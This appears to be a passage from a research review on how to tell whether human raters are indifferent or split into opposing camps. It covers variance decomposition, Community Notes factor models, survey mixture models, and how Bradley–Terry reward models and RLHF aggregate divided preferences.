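EM-DPO also needs a good starting point. If the models begin as identical copies, every rater is equally likely to belong to each type, so all the models receive the same training and stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping from a standard clustering algorithm, but they acknowledge that the result can depend on this choice. The analyst must also choose the number of types, and people's tastes may lie on a continuous spectrum with no natural number of groups.

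Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one rater can identify how much weight that rater gives to each feature of an answer, so an analyst with that data doesn't need types. But the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features, which makes this impractical for a reward model that relies on thousands of them.

### Items, raters and what is left over

Variance decomposition divides disagreement among its sources. In the framework of Chew and colleagues, a label can depend on the item's difficulty, the rater's general tendencies (such as strictness), the rater's interpretation of that particular item, and momentary noise.

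Camps appear in the interaction, the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of rater and item. If A scores +1 and B scores −1, and two equal camps give opposite answers on 20 items, with each camp favouring A on half of them, then every item and every rater averages 0. The item and rater parts are therefore zero, and all the variation is in the interaction. If the raters guess instead, the item and rater parts are again close to zero, but the remaining variation is noise. With one answer per rater and item, the interaction and the noise form a single remainder. To separate them, the analyst needs repeated answers or evidence that some raters share the same deviations.

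Chew and colleagues looked for shared deviations in VariErr, where four annotators had judged each other's explained labels as well as their own. They modelled 7,710 of these judgments. The variance of each component shows how much it affected whether a judge accepted a label:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Which item it was | 0.94 | 40% |
| Who judged the label | 1.16 | 49% |
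| Who wrote the label | 0.02 | 1% |
| The particular combination of writer and judge | 0.23 | 10% |

They take a dominant item component as a sign that there is one truth, which is sometimes hard to find. They take large differences between annotators, and between pairs of annotators, as a sign that each annotator has their own truth. They conclude that VariErr is closer to the second case.

The evidence for camps is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The largest component may only reflect that some judges are more lenient and accept more labels than others. Camps would produce the component for combinations of writer and judge, but that component is a tenth of the total and is based on only 16 combinations. In four of these, annotators judged their own labels, which they may have favoured. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut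 or learned from the same examples, rather than because they share a perspective.

The researchers also fitted two models of error, each using a different definition. When an error meant a departure from the consensus label, the odds were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. This is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. When an error meant a label that the annotator who gave it later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators thus tended to stand by their labels where others disagreed with them, as people with firm but different readings would.

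### How Community Notes places raters on a line

The largest system that looks for camps in this way is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts each rating as a sum:

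rating = overall level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's factor × note's factor)

The algorithm estimates all of these numbers from the ratings alone. A factor is a position on a line that represents viewpoint. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The note's helpfulness, which the researchers call its intercept, is the part of its appeal that neither viewpoint nor leniency explains.

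Two notes with evenly split ratings can look very different in this model. In the example below, the overall level is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and two equal camps have factors of 1 and −1.

| Note | Helpfulness | Factor | Prediction for one camp | Prediction for the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the camps | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Splits both camps evenly | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
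| Appeals to both camps | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A large note factor is evidence of two camps because the raters who like the note also tend to agree with each other about other notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses the note factor as a measure of polarization for this reason. A factor near zero means only that ratings of the note don't follow the division the model found. The raters may find the note mediocre, read it in different ways, or be divided in a way the model doesn't capture.

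In the original system, X published a note if its helpfulness was at least 0.40, so it would have published only the third note. The algorithm penalizes large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large factors, so it first explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

The line corresponds to political views. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared the line with independent data on ideology in 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main political divide. It also found that notes about four recent elections were less likely to appear than other notes, because few pleased both sides.

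### A second line of disagreement

Wojcik and colleagues used one factor because a second barely improved predictions on the small pilot dataset. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, repeated the analysis with 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. To find out how many factors the model needs, they took a later, smaller release of about 56 million ratings, held back 2 percent, and measured how well models with different numbers of factors predicted the held-back ratings. The first factor reduced the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, the second to 0.290, and the third hardly changed it.

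They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second axis wasn't just a matter of topic, they estimated raters' positions from notes that weren't about COVID or Ukraine, then predicted the ratings of notes that were. Adding the second axis reduced the error on COVID notes from 0.335 to 0.271. Raters therefore differ in a second way that carries over between topics, although this test doesn't confirm that the difference is trust in institutions.

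A model with only one axis can make camps look like a lukewarm response. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that divided left and right least, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also divided raters least on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. When Andreou and Sirivianos fitted a single axis, the notes that were most divisive on the second axis appeared weakly polarized and less helpful than average, and the model no longer showed their support among raters at one end of that axis. Some of these notes may have been worse. Adding the second axis does not raise their helpfulness scores, so X's rule would still reject them, but the model would show who supports them.

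Raters with at least 50 ratings form two clusters on the left–right axis, with a bimodality coefficient of 0.60, while the second axis is a gradient without separate groups. If raters with fewer ratings are included, the left–right coefficient falls to 0.38, because the algorithm pulls raters with little data toward the middle. A position near the middle can therefore reflect a lack of data rather than moderate views.

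### Where is the middle?

Ratings show how far apart people are, but not which of them is neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, illustrate this with three reviewers and two notes. Note A leans left, with a factor of −1, and note B leans right, with a factor of 1. Two descriptions produce identical ratings:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
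| Reviewers' positions | −0.5, 0 and 2 | −1.5, −1 and 1 |
| Quality of note A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8 and −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8 and −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6 and 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6 and 2.6 |

In the first description, the middle reviewer is neutral and note A is better. In the second, that reviewer leans left and note B is better. Gamba and colleagues prove that no method can choose between such descriptions from ratings alone. The Community Notes algorithm selects one because its penalties on large numbers move the neutral point toward the average reviewer. In their analysis, the algorithm ranks notes by true quality only if the average reviewer is neutral.

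This matters more for deciding which notes are good than for finding camps, since the distances between the reviewers are the same in both descriptions. The zero point for notes is also partly arbitrary. If raters on the right give lower ratings to everything, a model can treat them as stricter or all the notes as leaning further left. A note's factor is therefore most informative when compared with other notes' factors.

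Polis, an online tool for public consultation, starts from a similar analysis but then divides participants into groups. According to Wojcik and colleagues, it highlights content that people in all the groups agree with. Groups are easier to describe to the public than positions on a line, but a clustering algorithm will also divide a smooth gradient, such as the second axis on X, so the groups in Polis's output don't show that people form separate camps.

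### Centrists, guessers and people with mixed views

Political scientists face the same problem when they average one person's answers. Someone who gives liberal answers to half of a survey's questions and conservative answers to the rest has an average in the middle. That person may have moderate opinions, be guessing, or hold strong liberal views on some issues and strong conservative views on others. Broockman (2016) argued that averages hide people with such strong, mixed views, and found that people rarely support centrist policies when a survey offers them.

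Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, tried to separate these cases with a mixture model of yes-or-no policy questions. It has three types of respondent:

- **Ideological.** The respondent has a position on a left–right line, and the chance of a "yes" depends on how far that position is from a dividing point for the question.
- **Idiosyncratic.** Each question has its own chance of a "yes", which is the same for everyone of this type.
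- **Inattentive.** The chance of a "yes" is 50 percent for every question.

A centrist's answers are more predictable than a guesser's. Asked about raising the US minimum wage to $20 an hour and about lowering it to $5, a centrist would probably reject both, whereas a guesser would reject both a quarter of the time. Still, telling them apart with the model takes many questions. Suppose a centrist has an 80 percent chance of giving the answer the model predicts for a centrist, and a guesser has a 50 percent chance. Four such answers out of five are then only 2.6 times as likely from a centrist as from a guesser, while 16 out of 20 are 47 times as likely. Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that they needed at least 20 questions per person.

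Fowler and colleagues applied the model to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans from 2012 to 2018 and to a smaller survey with 133 questions. It classed about three quarters of respondents as ideological, including many with positions near the middle. Of the rest, it classed more as idiosyncratic than as inattentive. They found that moderates' votes depended four to five times as much on the candidates' ideologies as liberals' and conservatives' votes did. This suggests that moderates weren't just guessing, but people torn between strong views on different issues might also switch between candidates.

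In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) argue that the model exaggerates the number of centrists. The model can place ideological respondents anywhere on a line, but it assigns all idiosyncratic respondents the same set of answer probabilities. Some voters are liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones, and others are the reverse. The idiosyncratic type can represent one of these groups well but not both.

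If two equally large groups have opposite views on every question, their shared probabilities are all one half. The idiosyncratic type then becomes identical to the inattentive one, and the model describes neither group well. Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 2,500 voters with views on two separate sets of issues. The model classified one of the mixed groups as idiosyncratic and the other as ideological. Members of the second group appeared to be centrists because their liberal and conservative answers balanced out.

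In the real surveys, the respondents classed as idiosyncratic also formed a narrow cluster, which moved from one year to the next. Three quarters is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of people whose views fit on one line. The estimate depends on how much variety the model allows in the alternatives.

### Too few answers and patterns in noise

All of these methods need raters who have judged some of the same items. If there are 1,000 items and each rater judges 20 of them at random, two raters have on average 0.4 items in common, and about two thirds of pairs have none. Factor models can still connect two raters through others who judged some of the same items, but the estimates become uncertain. In the Community Notes pilot, half of the raters had rated eight notes or fewer, and Wojcik and colleagues had to exclude everyone with fewer than ten ratings. Voters on LM Arena cast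 few votes each, mostly on new prompts, so there is almost nothing to compare between them.

With limited data, patterns also appear by chance. When 100 raters guess on 20 items, some pairs happen to agree more than others, and the largest eigenvalue of their agreement table is about 10, compared with 1 if there were unlimited items. A clustering algorithm required to produce two groups will split even these raters, and the groups will seem to disagree because the algorithm put raters who happened to agree together.

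A good safeguard is to test whether the groups predict answers that the analyst didn't use to find them. Andreou and Sirivianos showed why this is better than measuring how much variation a pattern explains. They shuffled the ratings at random, which removed any trace of real viewpoints from the data, and fitted two axes again. The second axis still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' factors, but the model predicted held-back ratings no better than one without axes. The same test can help choose the number of groups or axes, since adding a useful one should improve predictions.

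### Splits that follow no wider pattern

Raters can also split into camps on one item that don't carry over to other items. Suppose the 100 raters have firm preferences on all 20 items and split 50–50 on each, but knowing a rater's view on one item doesn't help predict their view on another. Two raters would then agree on about 10 items, the same as if they had guessed. All the methods in this section would find no camps, even though half the raters firmly oppose the other half on every item.

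Camps whose members change from one issue to the next are likely to be common in politics. Researchers use the term "constraint" for the tendency of a person's political views on different issues to go together. Ibrahim and colleagues found ideological constraint in only 19 of the 83 countries where they could test for it. It was strongest in the United States, where much of the research on polarization takes place. We may have even less reason to expect the same people to side together each time on questions of style, such as whether an answer should use a table or end with a joke.

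A pattern across items can be good evidence of camps, but the lack of one doesn't show that raters are indifferent. When a split fits no such pattern, asking the same raters again is the more direct test.

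## What do AI reward models make of an even split?

Developers who train a reward model rarely ask raters the same question twice or check whether they fall into opposing groups. They usually just fit scores to the raters' picks. For a single pair of answers, A and B, if a share p of the picks go to A, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(p/(1 − p)). An even split therefore gives A and B equal scores, whether the raters are indifferent or opposed.

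### When the majority and the average disagree

Two answers can get equal scores even when raters value one more on average. The less valued answer can even score slightly higher, as in Aiyer and Shao's work on ranking AI models. Suppose 60 raters prefer A by 2 units and 40 prefer B by 4, and each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these units as score differences. A then wins about 54% of comparisons, although raters value B more by an average of 0.4 units.

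| Group | Chance that a member picks A | Contribution to A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 raters who prefer A by 2 | 88.1% | 52.8 points |
| 40 raters who prefer B by 4 | 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| All 100 raters | | 53.6% |

If units are comparable between people, B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, since 40 percent of people prefer B by 4 units and 60 percent prefer A by 2. Yet A wins 53.6 percent of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them gives A a reward 0.14 higher than B's. Strong preferences count for too little because the chance of picking a favourite can't exceed 100 percent. Doubling a preference from 2 units to 4 raises that chance only from 88 to 98 percent. If 56 percent of people preferred A and 44 percent preferred B, the picks would split almost exactly evenly, although B's average utility would be 0.64 higher.

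### Why training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's pick but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context and there are many options, standard training ranks the options by Borda count, which here means an option's average chance of beating another.

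At the best-fitting scores, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. If raters compare every pair equally often, predicted wins rise with an option's score, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. With two options this is majority rule, but with more, the order of A and B also depends on how each does against the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their preferences train the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

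The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. This condition fails when some options divide people and others don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two rankings can differ even if the majority favours the option with the higher average utility in every pair. Raters who understand the rule may also gain from misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

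### Why anonymous picks can't yield the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, but their proof assumes that raters without a tie always pick their favourite. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the problem to raters who waver. They prove that with anonymous data, at least two options and two types of user, the ranking by average reward can't be learned under any continuous model of choice. This includes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater's consistency reveals how strong their preferences are.

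The case of the 60 and 40 raters shows why. A share of 53.6 percent for A could also come from 100 identical raters who each prefer A by 0.14. The average preference favours B among the 60 and 40 raters but A among the identical raters, so any method that uses only the picks must be wrong about one of the two populations.

An example from Shirali and colleagues shows what standard training may choose when people are divided. Three equally large groups give scores to summaries of different lengths:

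| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons, while the short and long summaries split their comparisons evenly. The medium summary therefore comes first under the Borda count, although nobody likes it much. Indifferent raters would produce almost the same results for all three pairs.

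When two camps nearly balance, the mix of responses in the dataset can decide which one wins. In another of the paper's examples, half of the users score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, but users pick it over the first only 50.2 percent of the time. If the third response's share of the dataset rises from 2 to 4 percent, the first response overtakes the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues also estimated scores for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

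More informative data make two corrections possible. Pairs of picks by the same person reveal persistent disagreement, which Shirali and colleagues use to approximately correct direct preference optimization. If every type of user labels every pair, an exact method is possible, but it uses only the labels on which all types agree. Suppose one user prefers A by 2 and another prefers B by 4. Both pick A 1.6 percent of the time and both pick B 11.7 percent of the time. The ratio of the first chance to the second is exp(2 − 4), so it depends only on the sum of their preferences, which has the same sign as the average.

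Discarding every disagreement wastes data, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, no direct method of this kind can use the disagreements and still guarantee the right answer. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the problem but takes more resources. In a test with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 percent.

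### How much welfare can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the result can be. In its model, each user's utility for an option ranges from 0 to 1, and a number β sets how sharply users' choices respond to differences in utility. At a β of 5, a user who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

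Their main lower bound comes from a population whose picks split evenly on every pair. For example, suppose 20 raters value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80 value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At a β of 5, A wins 50.1 percent of its comparisons, and making the first group slightly smaller would bring that to exactly 50. The other options also split evenly among themselves. But A's average utility is 0.2, while that of every other option is 0.08. A method that uses one pick from each rater can't identify A, so if there are many options, it will probably choose one with less than half of A's average utility.

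In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when each user makes one comparison. This is about 2.5 for a β of 5 and 5 for a β of 10. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse. If nothing ties the language model to its starting point, its distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 for a β of 5.

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the language model hardly ever produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rarer ones badly, so its scores put the answers the language model chooses between in the wrong order. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. Gölz and colleagues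 prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare is lost on typical data.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that scores follow a normal distribution:

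chance of A over B = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so it can represent two separate peaks. Training adjusts the distributions to make the observed picks as probable as possible.

The method was first tested on whether it could detect hidden context in simulated data. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore rose with the number across the whole range, but the option 0.9 won only half of its comparisons, while 0.7 won 80 percent. Ordinary training ranked the options by Borda count, that is, by their share of wins. Distributional learning correctly gave wide spreads to the options above 0.8.

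The researchers then used HH-RLHF, a dataset of chatbot answers. Raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction applied. The table shows r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest is the estimated effect of hidden context.

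| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The method detected the conflict between the two instructions without labels for them. The spreads also helped resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. The version with fixed levels did so for 32.1 percent when the researchers used its average score, but for 13.4 percent when they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

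### What does the spread measure?

The picks on a single pair contain no information about the spread. If A and B have equal means, the formula gives Φ(0), or one half, whatever the two standard deviations are. Any estimate of the spread must come from the pattern across other pairs and the model's assumptions. Suppose A has a mean of 0 and faces a poor answer with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A wins 92 percent of the time if its own standard deviation is 1, and 65 percent if it is 5. A divisive answer therefore loses to bad answers and beats good ones more often than a less divisive answer with the same mean.

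Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, even with many pairs, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. A standard deviation of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself. If two equal camps have exactly opposite tastes, every pair splits evenly, and a model with equal means fits perfectly with any standard deviations.

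The spread also cannot show whether the variation lies within or between raters. The definition of hidden context covers both, and Siththaranjan and colleagues list random errors of judgment as one example. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard type of estimator can reliably recover the variance between users without information about who gave which answer.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem of scale by adding two labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. They prove that two bars are enough to identify both the mean and the standard deviation of an answer's scores if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose the bars are one unit apart. If 70 percent of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 30 percent put it above the high one, the standard deviation is 0.95. If the figures are 55 and 45 percent, the standard deviation is 4.0, because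 fewer judgments fall between the bars.

In their experiments, however, these labels came from other reward models or AI judges. The fitted spread may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict another model's score. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent two separate camps.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) describe a method that learns a quantity for each prompt and uses it to make training less sensitive to some prompts than to others. They found that language models trained this way did better in their tests, but they similarly caution that the quantity may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task, an unclear prompt or errors in the models used to estimate it.

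### How often do raters of AI answers disagree?

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained and released the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose developers had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one "significantly" or "slightly" better, or declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

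They count an item as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them reported ties or only slight preferences. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39 percent of MultiPref items and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 items.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging items from each dataset and listed ten causes. An item can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

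| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the task seems impossible | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
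| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences and unclear prompts rather than annotators' mistakes. Three of the researchers independently labelled another 50 items from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with chance-corrected scores of 0.59 and 0.58. But they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. When two answers differ greatly in length, the annotators may have disagreed for some other reason, or one of them may have chosen carelessly.

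The definition excludes the weakest opposition but still mixes slight and strong preferences. An item counts as diverging if one annotator significantly prefers A and another slightly prefers B. Zhang and colleagues therefore also identify items on which each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. These make up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2. So on most of MultiPref's diverging items, at least one answer had no annotator who significantly preferred it.

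Even the stricter label requires only one strong vote on each side, and nobody voted twice, so it doesn't establish that there are two groups with stable, opposing preferences. In HelpSteer2, an annotator who rates one of two equally good answers a point too high and the other a point too low will appear to have a significant preference.

The stated strength of a preference carries some information about whether annotators agree. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on a later dataset, HelpSteer3, by hiding one annotator's judgment when all the others favoured the same answer. The hidden annotator agreed 96.4 percent of the time when the others' preferences were slight, and in all 3,929 cases when they were stronger. This perfect agreement is surprising, and may result from how the dataset's developers selected items, since Wang, He and colleagues (2026) mention in *Diffusion Reward Models*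 that HelpSteer3 was carefully filtered. The main release of HelpSteer2 also left out items with high disagreement, so a developer who trains on filtered data may never see the most polarized items.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Each item had an average of 3.1 raters, and raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases.

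This figure counts any difference between ratings, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose half of people would choose 4, a quarter 3 and a quarter 5. Opinion then has a single peak, and nobody is more than one point from the most common rating. Three randomly chosen raters would still give at least two different ratings 84 percent of the time. The result therefore shows that identical ratings are rare, but it doesn't measure polarization and can't be compared with the rates of 39 and 24 percent.

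### Decisive scores for divided items

In theory, a pair that splits evenly should get equal scores. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often choose a clear winner. They trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, using either the majority label or every annotator's label. They then measured how confident each model was in its own favourite, where 0.5 means equal scores. The results for MultiPref were:

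| Test items | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's favourite | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences for each answer | 0.82 | 0.69 |

A confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. The models' confidence was as high on divided items as on items where annotators agreed, and slightly higher when the opposition was strong. Training on every label lowered confidence on all items but didn't change this pattern. On HelpSteer2, confidence was a little lower for diverging items than for agreed ones, but higher than for ties.

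A likely reason is that a reward model learns from thousands of pairs which features annotators usually prefer, such as more detail, and applies that to each new pair rather than fitting each pair separately. Two answers that differ sharply in detail may divide annotators strongly, but the model will score the more detailed one higher. Answers that most people call a tie probably differ less, so the gap between their scores is smaller. Ordinary reward models thus treat indifference and opposition somewhat differently, but they do so by favouring one side's answer more strongly when annotators are opposed.

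AI judges behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare the answers in MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8 percent of diverging items, 73.1 percent of agreed items and 42.6 percent of ties.

The researchers then trained models to flag strongly diverging items. They modified the mean-and-variance approach to use annotators' graded answers. A difference in scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a significant one. These fixed boundaries also set the scale of the spread. An item looks divisive if the spreads are large compared with the difference between the means. The table shows the chance that a model ranks a random strongly diverging item above a random item that doesn't strongly diverge, so guessing would score 0.5.

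| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on picks only | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded answers | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | Not available | 0.65 |

The researchers treated a small lead in the Bradley–Terry models as a sign of disagreement. This method did slightly worse than guessing, which makes sense if ties produce small leads and divided items produce large ones. The new models did better and predicted individual preferences about as accurately as before, but their score of 0.62 still means many false alarms and missed items. Using graded answers helped more than changing the formula alone.

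Another remedy treats all even splits alike. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) distinguish prompts with several good answers from pairs of answers that are near-paraphrases. This resembles the difference between divided and indifferent raters, but their training method doesn't use it. They have a language model judge each pair ten times, and when the judgments agree, the reward model must score the preferred answer higher by a larger margin. A five-to-five split adds nothing to the required margin, whatever caused the split. On prompts with several good answers, the method raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimates of public preference from 0.57 to 0.63.

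### Reward models with several peaks

Some newer reward models can represent opposed judgments as separate peaks. Wang and colleagues use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Their model starts with a random number and refines it in steps into a plausible score for an answer. Repeating this many times produces a sample of scores, which may have one peak or several. The researchers compared these samples with repeated human annotations and found more peaks on items where annotators disagreed more.

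The meaning of the peaks depends on the training data. One version learns from numerical ratings, so two peaks can reflect two clusters of actual ratings. The other learns from pairwise picks, which contain no scores, so Wang and colleagues assign a fixed positive target to each winner and a negative target of the same size to each loser. If answers of some kind win half of their comparisons, half of their targets are positive and half are negative, whether two camps disagree about them or indifferent raters choose at random. That version could therefore show two peaks in either case.

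*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also presents a reward model that predicts a full distribution of scores. It proposes treating a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty about an ambiguous comparison, and several peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. This distinction is reasonable if the model learns from ratings by many people, but not if it has only one anonymous pick per pair.

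## Why does the difference matter for pluralistic alignment?

When a group has to choose one of two options for everybody, there is a good case that it makes no difference whether the group is indifferent or split into camps. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules for turning votes into a group decision when each person can vote for A, for B or for neither. He proved that majority rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

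- It always gives exactly one result, which can be A, B or a tie.
- It depends on how many people cast each kind of vote, not on who they are.
- It treats the options alike, so if everyone reversed their vote, the result would also reverse.
- It responds to changes. If the result is A or a tie and someone moves toward A, the result is A.

Hansen (2009), in slides named after May's paper, explains why equal numbers must produce a tie. Suppose 50 people vote for A, 50 vote for B, and the rule picks A. If everyone reverses their vote, the rule must pick B. But each option still has 50 votes, so the result must stay the same. Only a tie avoids the contradiction. The argument also applies if all 100 people vote for neither. May's voters can report that they are indifferent, so majority rule ignores the difference between indifference and an even split even when the ballots record it.

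Some rules that break one of the conditions do distinguish indifference from polarized disagreement. If A needs more than twice as many votes as B to win, B wins a 50–50 vote, but 100 indifferent voters still produce a tie. Such a rule favours B, which may be reasonable if B is the status quo.

Averaging utilities, like majority rule, gives the same result for polarized disagreement as for indifference. Suppose one camp values A at 10 and B at 0, and an equally large camp values them the other way round. Both options have an average of 5. If everyone values both at 5 instead, the averages are the same, so in both cases a developer who wants the highest average can pick either option.

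### A third option and a personal answer

The case changes when there are more than two possibilities. Let C be a compromise that everyone values at 4.

| | Two camps | Everyone values A and B at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of A, and of B | 5 | 5 |
| Average value of C | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest value anyone gets from A or B | 0 | 5 |
| Lowest value anyone gets from C | 4 | 4 |
| Average if each person gets their favourite | 10 | 5 |

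A developer who maximizes the average picks A or B for either group. One who wants to protect the worst-off person picks C for the polarized group, but picking C for the indifferent group would make everyone in it worse off. A developer who can give different people different answers doubles the average in the polarized group and gains nothing in the indifferent one. Each option has the same average in both groups, so even a reward model that perfectly recovered average utility would not tell the groups apart.

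Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a similar example with two answers. One is worth 2 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who maximizes the product of people's utilities would choose the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. They point out that one comparison per rater is not enough to make such a choice. In models where a rater's values depend on known features of the answers, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the mix of rater types, which lets a developer optimize for any of these goals.

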